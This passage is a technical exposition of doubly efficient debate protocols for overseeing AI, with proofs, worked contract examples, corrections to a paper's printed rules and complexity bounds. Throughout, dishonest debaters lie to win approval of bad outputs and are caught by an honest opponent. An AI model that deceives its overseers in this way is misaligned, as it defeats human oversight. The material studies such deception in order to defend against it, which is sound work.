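The transcript protocol works only if V may skip most of a very long message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol that does not need this permission, because A never writes out the whole computation. Instead, A and B narrow their dispute to one half of the computation, then to half of that, and so on until a single step is left for V to check. Theorem 5.1 states what this costs. Suppose an oracle machine M decides L in T steps using S bits of memory. Then there is a debate protocol that deterministically decides L within these limits:

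- Each honest debater takes O(T log T) time.
- The judge takes O(S log T) time.
- The judge asks the oracle O(1) questions, again at most one.

The protocol uses no cross-examination, and V can read every message in full.

### One round, and the last step

The debaters argue about configurations, which are full snapshots of M, rather than transcript entries. At any moment the dispute concerns one stretch of the computation, given by a starting configuration u, a final configuration v and a number of steps t. A claims that M, started in u, is in v after t steps, and B denies this.

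The first stretch is the whole computation: u is the starting configuration of M on x, t is T, and v is a configuration in which M has halted with output 1. Many configurations may fit that description, so the protocol needs a way to determine v. M can erase its notes and return its head to the first cell before it outputs 1, which leaves only one possible v. Alternatively, A can state v in an opening message, and V can check that v has output 1.

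Halving is simplest if we assume that T is a power of two. *Dave* (2024), which presents an algorithm for settling disputes about computations on blockchains, makes the same assumption and explains that it loses no generality, because extra steps leave a finished computation unchanged. Padding the computation with these steps at most doubles T.

Each round then has three parts:

1. A states a configuration m, which should be M's configuration t/2 steps after u.
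2. B says which half is false, either the one from u to m or the one from m to v.
3. The half that B names becomes the new stretch, with t/2 steps.

After log₂ T rounds, the stretch is one step long. V runs M for one step from u, querying the oracle if the step requires it, and compares the result with v. If they match, V outputs 1 and A wins. Otherwise, V outputs 0 and B wins.

B's log T choices are just enough to identify one of T steps. If we write 0 when B chooses the first half and 1 when B chooses the second, the resulting binary number is the number of steps before the one V checks. B therefore picks a step, as in the transcript protocol, but does so one bit at a time while A supplies the configurations around it.

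V can run the last step with only u, the input and the oracle, so it need not rely on B for a list of relevant coordinates.

### Three debates about the contract

The protocol takes three rounds on the contract with eight clauses. As before, a configuration is a pair (clauses done, r), and r drops to 0 at clause 6. A claims that M ends in (8,1), so the first stretch runs from (0,1) to (8,1). The table shows three ways for A to lie, each against an honest B.

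| | A hides the bad clause | A admits the bad clause but not the result | A lies in its first message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1: A states | (4,1), true | (4,1), true | (4,0), false |
| B names | second half | second half | first half |
| Round 2: A states | (6,1), false | (6,0), true | (2,1), true |
| B names | first half | second half | second half |
| Round 3: A states | (5,1), true | (7,0), true | (3,1), true |
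| B names | second half | second half | second half |
| Last stretch | (5,1) to (6,1) | (7,0) to (8,1) | (3,1) to (4,0) |
| V asks about | clause 6 | nothing | clause 4 |
| V computes | (6,0) | (8,0) | (4,1) |

A loses all three debates. In the first, B chooses the second half, then the first, then the second. Writing 1 for second and 0 for first gives 101, which is 5 in binary. Five steps come before the disputed one, so V checks step 6. According to the oracle, clause 6 is unacceptable, so M would have reached (6,0), not (6,1) as A claimed.

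In the second debate, A's original claim about the result is false, but A tells the truth in every round. V can reject that claim without human judgement, as it could when A told the same lie in the transcript protocol.

In the third debate, A falsely claims that one of the first four clauses is unacceptable, even though A wants the contract approved. V asks about clause 4 and learns that it is acceptable. This contradicts A's last claim, that M goes from (3,1) to (4,0), so the contract fails.

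To win reliably, B needs to name a stretch that begins in a true configuration and ends in a false one. In round 2 of the first debate, A states (6,1), which is false, and both halves of the current stretch end in a false configuration. Clauses 7 and 8 are acceptable, so M would go from (6,1) to (8,1) if it were ever in (6,1). If B names this second half, A states (7,1), V finds no error in either remaining step, and V accepts the bad contract.

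### Soundness: a true start and a false end

Let C_i be the configuration that M really reaches after i steps. Suppose x is not in L, and the current stretch runs from step i to step i + t, with claimed endpoints u and v. An honest B can keep the following statement true in every round:

u = C_i and v ≠ C_(i+t)

The start of the disputed stretch is true and its end is false. This statement remains true after every round, so it is called an invariant.

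The invariant holds initially. The first u is the starting configuration, which follows directly from x. M outputs 0 on x, so a final configuration with output 1 must be false.

Now suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of a round, and A′ states some middle configuration m. B runs M from u for t/2 steps and obtains the true middle configuration. There are two cases:

- If m is true, B names the second half. It starts at m, which is true, and ends at v, which is false.
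- If m is false, B names the first half. It starts at u, which is true, and ends at m, which is false.

The invariant therefore holds for the next stretch for every message m that A′ might choose. This includes messages that are not configurations, since they differ from the true configuration.

After log T rounds, t = 1. V runs M for one step from u = C_i and gets C_(i+1). By the invariant, v ≠ C_(i+1), so V outputs 0.

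Unlimited computing power does not help A′, because the argument does not depend on how A′ chose m. A′ may also wait for each of B's choices before deciding on its next lie, which would have let it avoid being caught in the transcript protocol. Waiting does not help here, because A′ has already stated both ends of the stretch, or the rules have fixed them, before it chooses the middle. A configuration determines everything M does next, so correct steps cannot lead from a true start to a false end.

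Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a slightly weaker invariant in their proof. They require only that the stretch is not a correct run of M, meaning that M started in u does not reach v in t steps. No choice of m can then make both halves correct, so B can always name an incorrect half. This gives B a few more winning moves. In the third debate, for example, B could also have named the second half, from (4,0) to (8,1). Its start is false, but M cannot get from r = 0 to r = 1, so A would still have lost.

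### Completeness: every endpoint is real

Suppose x is in L. Then M outputs 1, so the claimed final configuration is the one M reaches. The starting configuration is also correct, and an honest A states the correct middle configuration in every round. So whichever half B′ chooses, both of its endpoints are configurations that M reaches at those times.

The last stretch therefore runs from C_i to C_(i+1) for some i. V runs one step from C_i, gets C_(i+1), and outputs 1. B′ can steer the debate to any of the T steps, but all of them are correct. For example, if all eight clauses of the contract are acceptable, B′ can choose which clause V asks about, but the oracle will approve it.

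### Corrections to the printed protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the idea correctly in the main text of their paper, but the full specification in the appendix has three slips, so it does not quite match the protocol above. The slips appear in both the 2023 version and the conference version.

The first slip reverses B's choice. B is supposed to send 1 if A is lying about the first half and 0 if A is lying about the second. But the next rule continues on the second half after a 1 and on the first half after a 0, so the debate always moves to the half that B did not dispute. On the contract with the bad clause 6, A can state (4,1), which is true. B sends 0 to dispute the second half, but the debate moves to the stretch from (0,1) to (4,1), which contains no error. A tells the truth from then on, and V approves the contract. Swapping the two cases in the second rule fixes this.

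The rules also never say what the claimed final configuration is. They set the start of the first stretch and its length, but not its end. If A could leave the end open, it could take it to be (8,0), the configuration in which M really finishes. Every later claim would then be true, and A would win a debate about a contract that M rejects. Either of the two ways of choosing v given earlier closes this gap. (The rules also set the start of the stretch to x, the input itself, where they need the starting configuration of M on x.)

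The third slip is in the judge's check. The printed rules have V check that "the final two configurations output by A" form one step of M, but V should check the two endpoints of the last stretch. One of these is always A's last message, but the other may be much older or may not be one of A's messages from the rounds. In the second debate in the table, A's last two messages are (6,0) and (7,0). M does go from (6,0) to (7,0), so under the printed rule V would approve the contract without checking the false step from (7,0) to (8,1).

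None of these slips affects the theorem, and the printed proof makes sense once they are corrected. (It also refers to a Step 3, although the protocol has only two steps.)

In the printed rules, V checks that each of A's messages is a valid configuration. The invariant shows that the verdict doesn't depend on this check, because an honest A sends only valid configurations, and an honest B treats an invalid one as false and names the first half. V does need to limit the length of messages, since A′ could otherwise send one too long for V to read in the time allowed. The sender of a message that exceeds the limit should lose the debate.

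### What each participant spends

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an honest A only has to run M once. That is true if A saves every configuration, which takes about 80 gigabytes for a run of 80 million steps with configurations of 8,000 bits.

A can also recompute. At the start of each round, A keeps a copy of u and runs M from there to the middle. If B names the second half, A continues from the middle. If B names the first half, A goes back to the copy and runs half as far. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which describes a similar procedure for disputes between two parties, has the players save and advance states in this way. The total number of steps is

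T/2 + T/4 + … + 1 = T − 1

so recomputing takes no more steps than a single full run, and A needs to store only a couple of configurations at a time.

For B, the paper's proof has M run for t/2 steps from u and another t/2 steps from m, which makes t steps in a round. Since t halves each time, the total is

T + T/2 + … + 2 = 2T − 2

or 14 steps for the eight-clause contract. B can in fact leave out the second run. If M gets from u to m, the second half must be the false one, and if it doesn't, B names the first half. This brings B's total down to T − 1 steps, or 7 for the contract.

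Simulating one step takes O(log T) time, as in the transcript protocol, so both debaters stay within O(T log T). They must also write or read log T configurations, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not count separately. This fits within the same limit because M can reach at most one new cell per step, so a configuration is never much longer than T bits.

V reads about log T configurations of O(S) bits each. Checking the last step takes another O(S) time, because V has to confirm that nothing changed except around M's head. The total time is O(S log T). The last step contains at most one oracle query.

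This count assumes that S includes the input or that V can look up the part of the input needed for the last step. In the contract example, V has to find the text of clause 6 in x.

### When M needs a lot of memory

V's time depends on S, which can range from a few thousand bits to roughly T. S is at least l, the length of one oracle query, because M has to write the query down before sending it to the oracle.

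In the earlier example of a contract with 10,000 clauses of 8,000 bits each, T is about 80 million. If M keeps only the current clause and a few counters in memory, S is a little over 8,000. The debate takes 27 rounds, so V reads roughly 27 × 8,000 = 216,000 bits, far fewer than M's 80 million steps.

Now suppose M builds up an annotated copy of the whole contract so that it can check each clause against all the earlier ones. S then grows to about 80 million bits. Each configuration that A states is as long as the contract, and V reads 27 of them, which is more than 2 billion bits in total. V would finish sooner by running M itself. In general, V saves time only if S is well below T/log T, which here is about 3 million bits, or the length of about 370 clauses.

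The saving in human judgements does not depend on S, because V runs only one step of M however large the configurations are. If the judge has plentiful computation but human attention is scarce, the halving protocol can be worthwhile even where it increases V's total running time. However, the question put to a person may be longer if they have to see several clauses together to judge one of them.

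### Halving in complexity theory

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that many classical proofs about PSPACE use the same halving idea. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) names the best known of these, the proof that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. TQBF asks whether a logical formula is true when each of its variables comes with "there is" or "for every".

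The classical proof expresses "M gets from u to v in t steps" as a formula by writing that there is an m such that, for each half of the run (u to m and m to v), M gets from the start of that half to its end in t/2 steps. This mentions the shorter run only once, so each level adds a number of symbols proportional to S, and the whole formula has length O(S log T), the same as the limit on V's time in Theorem 5.1. Writing a separate statement for each half would double the number of statements at each level, making the formula about T times as long after log T levels.

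The debate turns this formula into a game in which A chooses m, corresponding to "there is", and B chooses a half, corresponding to "for every". The classical proof also covers runs that take exponentially many steps, which no polynomial-time debater could carry out.

Rothblum also describes a version with one prover and no opponent. The prover states the middle configuration, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to pursue. The messages have the same total length, O(S log T), and the honest prover does little more than run M. But a lying prover can keep one half true in every round, and once the coin picks the true half, the verifier can no longer catch the lie. The verifier catches it only if all log T tosses pick the false half, which happens with probability 1/T. This probability is one in eight for the eight-clause contract and less than one in 80 million for the contract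 with 10,000 clauses. B runs M to choose the half instead of tossing a coin, which raises the probability from 1/T to 1.

The gap between one prover and two is somewhat wider than Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper. They compare Theorem 5.1 with a single-prover protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum, and give its time as O(S² polylog T), where "polylog" means a fixed power of the logarithm. But Rothblum, who co-wrote that protocol, says that its verification time grows with T^σ, where the constant σ can be as small as one likes but not zero. He adds that no known single-prover protocol with efficient provers achieves a power of log T without cryptographic assumptions. Theorem 5.1 does not need these assumptions because its protocol has a second debater.

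### Halving between two competing servers

The closest precedent is a method for delegating computation to untrusted cloud servers. A client with a weak computer sends the same task to several servers and wants the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum give a protocol with a logarithmic number of rounds in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). They first published it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), together with a prototype called Quin that checks ordinary Windows programs. Kol and Raz (2014) independently proposed delegating a computation to competing clouds.

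*VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes a later system built on Quin in which a client resolves a disagreement between two servers. The client asks both servers for the state of the computation after n/2 of its n steps. If they agree, it asks about step 3n/4, and if they disagree, about step n/4. It keeps halving the interval until it finds two consecutive states where the servers agree on the first but not the second. The client can then find out which server is right about that one step.

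This is the same invariant in another form. One of the servers is honest, so any state both report is correct, and where they disagree, the dishonest server's state is wrong. The main difference is that both servers report states and the client compares them, whereas in the debate only A reports states and B does the comparing.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol also avoids the problem with large memories by using a collision-resistant hash function. Such a function turns a state of any size into a short string, and finding two states with the same string is infeasible. *Specular* (2022), a proposal for running programs on blockchains, explains that the servers send these strings during the search instead of entire states. The client asks for the state before the disputed step only at the end, and checks it against the string it already has. With further refinements, a server need not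 reveal all of that state. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, the referee's effort grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the state.

Hashing would also greatly reduce V's work in Theorem 5.1, but it would weaken the guarantee. Definition 4.1 allows a dishonest debater unlimited computing power, so it could find two different states with the same hash and reveal whichever one suited it. The transcript protocol removes S from the bounds on V's work without this weakness.

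Theorem 5.1 extends these protocols mostly in the last step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's client can run that step itself because it is an ordinary program instruction, whereas V may have to ask a person. The proof hardly changes, because it relies only on each configuration having exactly one correct successor, which a fixed oracle ensures.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), a more recent paper in the same line of work, also gives protocols that need only one difficult check. In one example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction takes a laboratory experiment. In the simplest protocols, two competing provers report all the values the researcher needs. If the reports differ, the researcher checks one disputed value and from then on uses the reports of the prover who was right. The researcher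 doesn't need halving, because any reported value can be checked without knowing the others. In a long computation, each step depends on the ones before it, so B first has to lead V to a step whose starting point is correct.

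## How much the judge reads and asks

Both protocols end with V checking a single step, and by the theorems V asks the oracle "a constant number" of questions. This constant doesn't cover how much of the debate V reads or how long V spends computing, both of which grow with the length of the computation.

### Questions, bits and running time

Suppose M takes T = 2^20 steps (about a million), uses S = 10,000 bits of memory and makes oracle queries of l = 500 bits. Then log T = 20. The table compares the two protocols with a V that runs M itself, without the debaters. The running times omit constant factors.

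| | V runs M itself | Halving protocol | Transcript protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle questions V asks | About 2,000 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Bits V reads from the debate | None | About 200,000 | About 10,500 |
| V's running time | T, about 1,000,000 | S log T = 200,000 | l log T = 10,000 |

The figure of 2,000 questions assumes that M writes out each question from scratch, which takes 500 steps. In that case, at most one step in 500 gets an answer from the oracle. The rest are mechanical, such as copying a letter of a clause, and V can check them without asking anyone. But a dishonest B′ can deliberately point to a step that needs a human judgement, so it is safest to plan for one question per debate.

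In the transcript protocol, V reads mostly addresses. B lists up to 500 positions at 20 bits each, while the entries at those positions total only 500 bits. If everyone knows in advance which entries each step depends on, as with a circuit, B can leave out the list. V then reads 522 bits: the 20-bit step number, the 500 entries that make up the question, the disputed entry and the final entry. V's running time stays at about 10,000, because V must still compute a 20-bit address for every entry it looks up.

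In the halving protocol, V reads 20 configurations, most of which are irrelevant to the last step. If V could skip parts of the debate, it could read B's 20 choices, work out which step they lead to, and read only the configurations just before and after that step. V would then read about 20,000 bits, still far more than it reads in the transcript protocol.

### What one question can cost

In the theorems, a question counts as one query however long it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their method would allow feedback on a whole contract after a human rater sees a small, fixed number of sentences. This is true only if l stays the same as contracts get longer.

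Suppose M must check whether any two clauses contradict each other in a contract with 10,000 clauses of 8,000 bits each. If M puts the whole contract in a single question, l is 80 million bits. The debate then saves no human time, because the person who answers V's question has to read all of it.

M could instead ask about each pair of clauses separately. There are about 50 million pairs, so M needs about 800 billion steps to write out the questions, and the debaters' work grows accordingly. But V still asks only one question, and the person reads two clauses. The human time a debate saves therefore depends on how finely M divides the task.

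V can ask a single question because B predicts the other answers. But B and V together need the oracle's answers on all eight clauses of the earlier contract to be certain of the verdict. Suppose all eight clauses are acceptable, but B and V between them consult the oracle on only seven. If the eighth clause were bad, a dishonest A′ could send the same messages, and B and V would get the same seven answers. They would then wrongly reach the same verdict.

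Li and colleagues prove a more general limit of this kind for problems that break down into a tree of smaller claims. They treat B and V as a single checker and count the oracle queries of both. They also point out that doubly efficient debate would cut the judge's queries on such a tree to one, but the running time would still be proportional to the size of the whole tree. A tree with five levels of splitting, in which every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

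The total number of human judgements in training also grows with the number of debates, which the theorems do not bound.

### Counting every bit

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's effort by the number of bits it reads. Their model has no oracle. The debaters argue about f(x), where f is a fixed function that takes an input x of n bits and returns 0 or 1. V can read bits of x and of the debate one at a time, and can choose each bit based on those it has already read.

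The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which some set of rules lets V always reach the correct answer by reading at most ℓ bits, provided the honest debater plays well. Bits of x and bits of the debate both count towards ℓ. The debate can be any length.

For example, let x be the answers on the eight clauses, already written down as bits, and let f(x) be 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The debater arguing for 0 names a clause, which takes three bits. V reads those three bits and the answer on that clause, which it outputs. If there is a clause with answer 0, the debater can name it, and if there isn't, every clause gives 1. V therefore reads four bits instead of eight.

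### The upper bound: log(size) + 3

For a general function f, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version of the transcript protocol. Suppose a circuit of s gates computes f, and each gate takes two bits and outputs one. All parties know the circuit. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate.
3. V reads Bob's pointer, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input to the gate is a bit of x, V reads it from x itself.

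V outputs 1 if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if Bob has pointed to the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise V outputs 0. The pointer takes log s bits and the gate takes three, so

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3

If f(x) = 0, an honest Alice writes the true values. Every gate's value follows from its inputs and the output gate's value is 0, so V outputs 0 wherever Bob points. If f(x) = 1 and Alice writes 1 for the output gate, Bob points to it and wins. If she writes 0, at least one of her values is false. The first false value in circuit order has true inputs, so it does not follow from them, and Bob wins by pointing to that gate.

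The paper has a second upper bound that is better for shallow circuits. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The debaters start at the output gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a single bit of x. V reads their choices and that bit, so DQC(f) is at most the depth plus 1. The example with eight answers is a case of this with depth 3. The first bound is much better for deep circuits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the second bound is 1,001 bits and the first is 23.

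### The lower bound: more than log n

V cannot do much better than this if f depends on every bit of x, meaning that for each bit there is some input where changing that bit alone changes f(x). Since V follows fixed rules, the first place it looks is always the same. The second place depends on what it found at the first, so there are two possibilities, then four for the third, and so on. Over all possible inputs and debates, V can look at no more than

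1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1

different places. Every bit of x must be one of them. If V never looked at some bit under any circumstances, changing that bit could not change which debater is able to win, and so f could not depend on it. Hence n ≤ 2^ℓ − 1, which means that ℓ is greater than log n.

For the eight answers, ℓ must be greater than 3, so the four bits V reads are the fewest possible. For an input of a million bits, V must read at least 20 of them.

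The judge needs very few bits, but the number depends on how hard the problem is. For a million-bit input, the upper bound is 23 bits if the circuit is about as large as the input, and 3 log n + 3, or 63, if the circuit has n³ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 bits are enough however hard the problem is, which is roughly right for the smaller circuit.

### Which functions need only O(log n) bits

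The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that the functions with DQC(f) = O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains every problem that a machine can solve with polynomial memory if it also receives advice. The advice is a string of polynomial length that can depend on n but must be the same for all inputs of length n. The theorem involves advice because DQC allows V to have different rules for each n, without requiring one program that produces them all.

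The proof that O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in this class starts from the 2018 result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. That judge might read the whole debate, so the proof adds a step. After the original debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation as the gates of a circuit, Bob points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. The circuit has polynomially many gates, so Bob's pointer takes O(log n) bits. Repeating this step on the new judge doesn't help, because its rules may need a circuit so large that the pointer is no shorter.

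Conversely, suppose V reads at most a log n bits for some constant a. By the counting argument above, V can look at fewer than n^a different places. The debaters can skip any round that V never looks at, because the honest debater can imagine some reply from its opponent and carry on from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length. V's rules fit into a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice. A machine with polynomial memory can then work out which debater has a winning strategy.

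### Judges who toss coins

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge can save at most a few bits by choosing at random which ones to read and accepting an occasional mistake. If f depends on all n of its input bits, a randomised judge who errs at most one time in three still has to read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input.

For each position i, the proof takes two inputs that differ only at that position and have different answers. The debater arguing for 0 plays as it would on the input whose answer is 0, and the debater arguing for 1 plays as it would on the other. The same debate can therefore occur on both inputs, with one debater honest in each case. A judge who doesn't read bit i cannot tell the inputs apart and gets one of them wrong. A judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits misses the position where the inputs differ in at least seven-eighths of the pairs,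 so it errs at least 7/16 of the time on an input picked at random from these pairs.

The lower bound of log n − 3 comes from the bits of x that the judge reads, which DQC counts. This is consistent with a 1995 theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor, which Drucker describes in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. By that theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a debate that a randomised judge can check by reading a constant number of its bits. The judge may also read all of x, but those bits aren't counted.

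### A link to circuit size

The upper bound also implies that if V needs many bits for f, then every circuit for f must be large. Suppose someone proved that DQC(f) ≥ log n + 6 for some problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time machine can check. Since DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3, we would have log s ≥ log n + 3, and so s ≥ 8n.

This would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best lower bound proved for a specific problem of this kind at about 5n. Until someone improves that bound enough, nobody can show that any particular problem in NP requires the judge to read at least log n + 6 bits. Such problems may exist, but proving that one does is at least as hard as a problem complexity theorists have failed to solve for decades.

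### One question and log T bits

The 2023 theorems limit the judge to a constant number of oracle questions, while the 2026 theorem limits it to reading a logarithmic number of bits. These limits are consistent because naming one of T steps takes log T bits, but judging that step takes at most one oracle question. In the example with T = 2^20, B's pointer is 20 bits long. The 2023 theorems count reading it as part of V's running time, not as a question. The number of bits could not be constant anyway, because there is a lower bound of log n.

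Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the bits V reads as taking human time, but software could follow the pointer and check an ordinary gate. In the 2023 model, only the oracle question needs a person. In the circuit version of the example, the person reads the 500 bits of the question and software handles the other 22.

One of the paper's open problems is how questions to people would change the 2026 count. The transcript protocol gives an upper bound, though other rules might do better. For a circuit whose oracle gates take l bits each, V reads at most about log s + l bits and asks one question.

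The 2026 results don't limit how much computation an honest debater needs, because they give both debaters unlimited computing power. This matters little for the log s + 3 bound, where an honest debater only has to compute the values of s gates. In the PSPACE/poly theorem, however, the honest debater may need exponential time to find its winning moves, even though V reads only O(log n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters' time is limited.

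## Which problems each kind of debate decides, and what honesty costs

The transcript protocol and the halving protocol both start from a given machine M, so the honest debater only has to run it. Many questions come without such a machine. A client may want a contract written rather than checked, which requires finding wording that works. Other questions, such as which player can force a win in a long board game, seem to require searching every possible line of play. Debate can settle both kinds of question with a judge who has little time, but the honest debater may need far more time to find its winning moves.

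### Running a given procedure

P^O is the class of problems that an oracle machine with access to O can decide in polynomial time. Reviewing a finished contract clause by clause is one example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes solving such problems as executing a "program" written in natural language, where some instructions call for human judgement.

By Theorem 5.3, every problem in P^O has a doubly efficient debate, in which the honest debater only has to run M.

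With a fixed oracle O, doubly efficient debate can decide only languages in P^O. If a protocol (A, B, V) meets Definition 4.1 for a language L with c = 1 and s = 0, the two prescribed strategies can play each other on any input x. V's verdict is then correct, because A's strategy wins against every opponent, including B, when x is in L, and B's strategy wins against every opponent, including A, when it is not. All three machines run in polynomial time, so together they form a single polynomial-time oracle machine that decides L.

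An honest debater with limited time could therefore work out the answer without any debate. The debate gives V a reason to trust that answer without repeating the work.

### Offering a solution

Suppose a client asks a law firm whether there is a contract that meets their brief. The contract needs 50 clauses, and the firm has three standard wordings for each. The clauses have to be consistent with each other. If one allows 60 days for payment, another cannot cancel the contract after 30 days without payment.

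M checks a finished draft with 1,275 oracle queries, 50 to test whether each clause suits the brief and 1,225 to test whether each pair of clauses is compatible. Finding a draft that passes may be much harder, because there are 3^50 possible drafts, or about 7 × 10^23. A drafter can't choose each wording separately, since a choice for one clause can rule out choices for many others. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every puzzle of this kind.

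The class NP^O contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check in this sense. A language L is in NP^O if there is a polynomial-time oracle machine M such that x belongs to L exactly when M(x, w) = 1 for some string w, called a witness, of length polynomial in n. Here x is the brief, w is a draft, and M is the procedure that checks the draft against the brief.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for overseeing AI, because they cover a model that proposes a plan and gives a long argument that it will work. In the earlier caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan for reviewing the studies. Here the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the model must produce and justify a plan. The plan and its justification are the witness. M checks that each step of the witness is clearly correct, then carries out the plan.

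Theorem 7.1 extends the transcript protocol to this class. Suppose L is in NP^O, and M checks a witness in T steps with oracle questions of length l. Then there is a debate protocol with cross-examination that deterministically decides L, "given a witness w". V takes O(l log T) time and asks O(1) questions, which again means at most one. The protocol has two parts:

1. A states a witness w.
2. A and B run the transcript protocol on the input (x, w). A claims that M(x, w) = 1, and B disputes this.

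The proof is short given Theorem 5.3. If x is in L, A states a w for which M(x, w) = 1. A is then on the correct side in the transcript protocol and wins against any B′. If x is not in L, then M(x, w) = 0 for every w, so B is on the correct side and wins whichever w A′ states.

B only has to refute the draft that A′ offered, not show that no contract could meet the brief. It therefore runs M once instead of searching through 7 × 10^23 drafts. Suppose A′ offers a draft with the two incompatible payment clauses and writes in its transcript that they are compatible. B points to that entry, and V asks a person whether the clauses are compatible. The person says no, so V rejects the draft after one human judgement instead of 1,275.

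As with the messages in the earlier protocols, A must state w before B objects, and the rules should limit the length of w.

The theorem gives the honest debater's time as O(T) in both the 2023 version and the conference version. This appears to be a mistake, because according to the proof the running times are the same as in Theorem 5.3, which gives O(T log T). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list both theorems under O(T log T) in the conference version's table of results.

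### When A has no solution to offer

Theorem 7.1 relies heavily on the condition "given a witness w", which means that an honest A receives the witness before the debate begins. The time limit covers checking and defending the witness, but not finding it.

Suppose a suitable contract exists, but A has searched for a week without finding one. A still has to state some w, and every draft it can offer fails M's check. B refutes the draft and V outputs 0, which is wrong because the correct answer to the client's question is yes. The table shows all the cases, assuming both debaters otherwise play well.

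| | A offers a draft that works | A has no draft that works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A suitable contract exists | V outputs 1, correctly | V outputs 0, wrongly |
| No suitable contract exists | Cannot happen | V outputs 0, correctly |

The theorem rules out the wrong verdict by assumption, and ruling it out any other way would settle an open problem. If a doubly efficient protocol decided every problem in NP^O without giving A the witness, the argument about playing A against B would show that P^O = NP^O. When the oracle is of no help, this would mean that P = NP, where P and NP are the same classes without an oracle. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different.

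As long as B plays its prescribed strategy, V never approves a bad draft, whether or not A had help, so the error can occur in only one direction. A client who wants a usable contract can therefore rely on an approval, and can ask for another draft after a rejection. But a rejection shows only that one draft failed, so it is much less useful to a client who wants to know whether the brief is impossible.

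### Adding more moves

In Theorem 7.1, A makes a proposal and B replies by naming one of T steps. B can find a wrong step by running M. The computation needed for honest play changes if B has to choose its reply from a much larger set.

Suppose the client asks for a contract that meets the brief and that no business partner could exploit. A offers a draft, and B has to describe a scheme that exploits it. V can easily check whether a given scheme works. But if a scheme takes 100 bits to describe, there are 2^100 possible schemes, or about 10^30. If A offers a bad draft, B may have to search through all of these schemes to find one that works, and giving A a good draft in advance doesn't help B with that search.

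In 2018, Irving and colleagues classified what debate can do according to the number of moves. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They also compared each level of this classification with a way of training AI systems.

| Moves before H decides | Question that H settles | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
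| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Does H accept x? | P | Supervised learning, where people supply the answers |
| A states w | Is there a w that H accepts? | NP | Reinforcement learning, where people judge the answers |
| A states w, B replies with y | Is there a w that H accepts whatever y is? | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many, in turn | As above, with more alternations | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

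The contract that nobody can exploit belongs to the third row. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the input, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The 2018 theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the correct answer.

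### A debate over three variables

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas. A Boolean variable is either 0 or 1, and a Boolean formula combines such variables with AND, OR and NOT. A quantified formula also puts "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) in front of each variable. Here is one with three variables:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x OR y) AND (y ≠ z)

It claims that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes both brackets true. (The condition y ≠ z is short for a combination of AND, OR and NOT.)

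To debate this claim, A and B set the variables in order from left to right. A argues that the formula is true and sets the variables marked "there is". B argues that it is false and sets those marked "for every". The judge then substitutes the three values and computes the result. A wins if it is 1, and B wins if it is 0.

| A sets x | B sets y | A's best choice of z | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
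| 0 | 0 | Either | 0, B wins |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, A wins |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, A wins |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, A wins |

A should start with x = 1, which makes the first bracket true. Whatever B chooses for y, A then wins by setting z to the opposite value, so the formula is true.

If A starts with x = 0, B sets y = 0, which makes the first bracket false, and A loses the debate despite having the correct side. The order of the variables also matters. If A had to set z before B set y, B could make y equal to z, so the formula is false with its variables in that order.

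The same reasoning works for any number of variables. Suppose only the last variable is left to choose. If A chooses it, A can force a win exactly when at least one of its two values makes the formula 1, which is what "there is" means. If B chooses it, A can force a win exactly when both values make the formula 1, which is what "for every" means. Once we know who can win from every position with one variable left, we can work out who can win with two left, and so on back to the start. So A can force a win from the start exactly when the quantified formula is true.

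### From formulas to all of PSPACE

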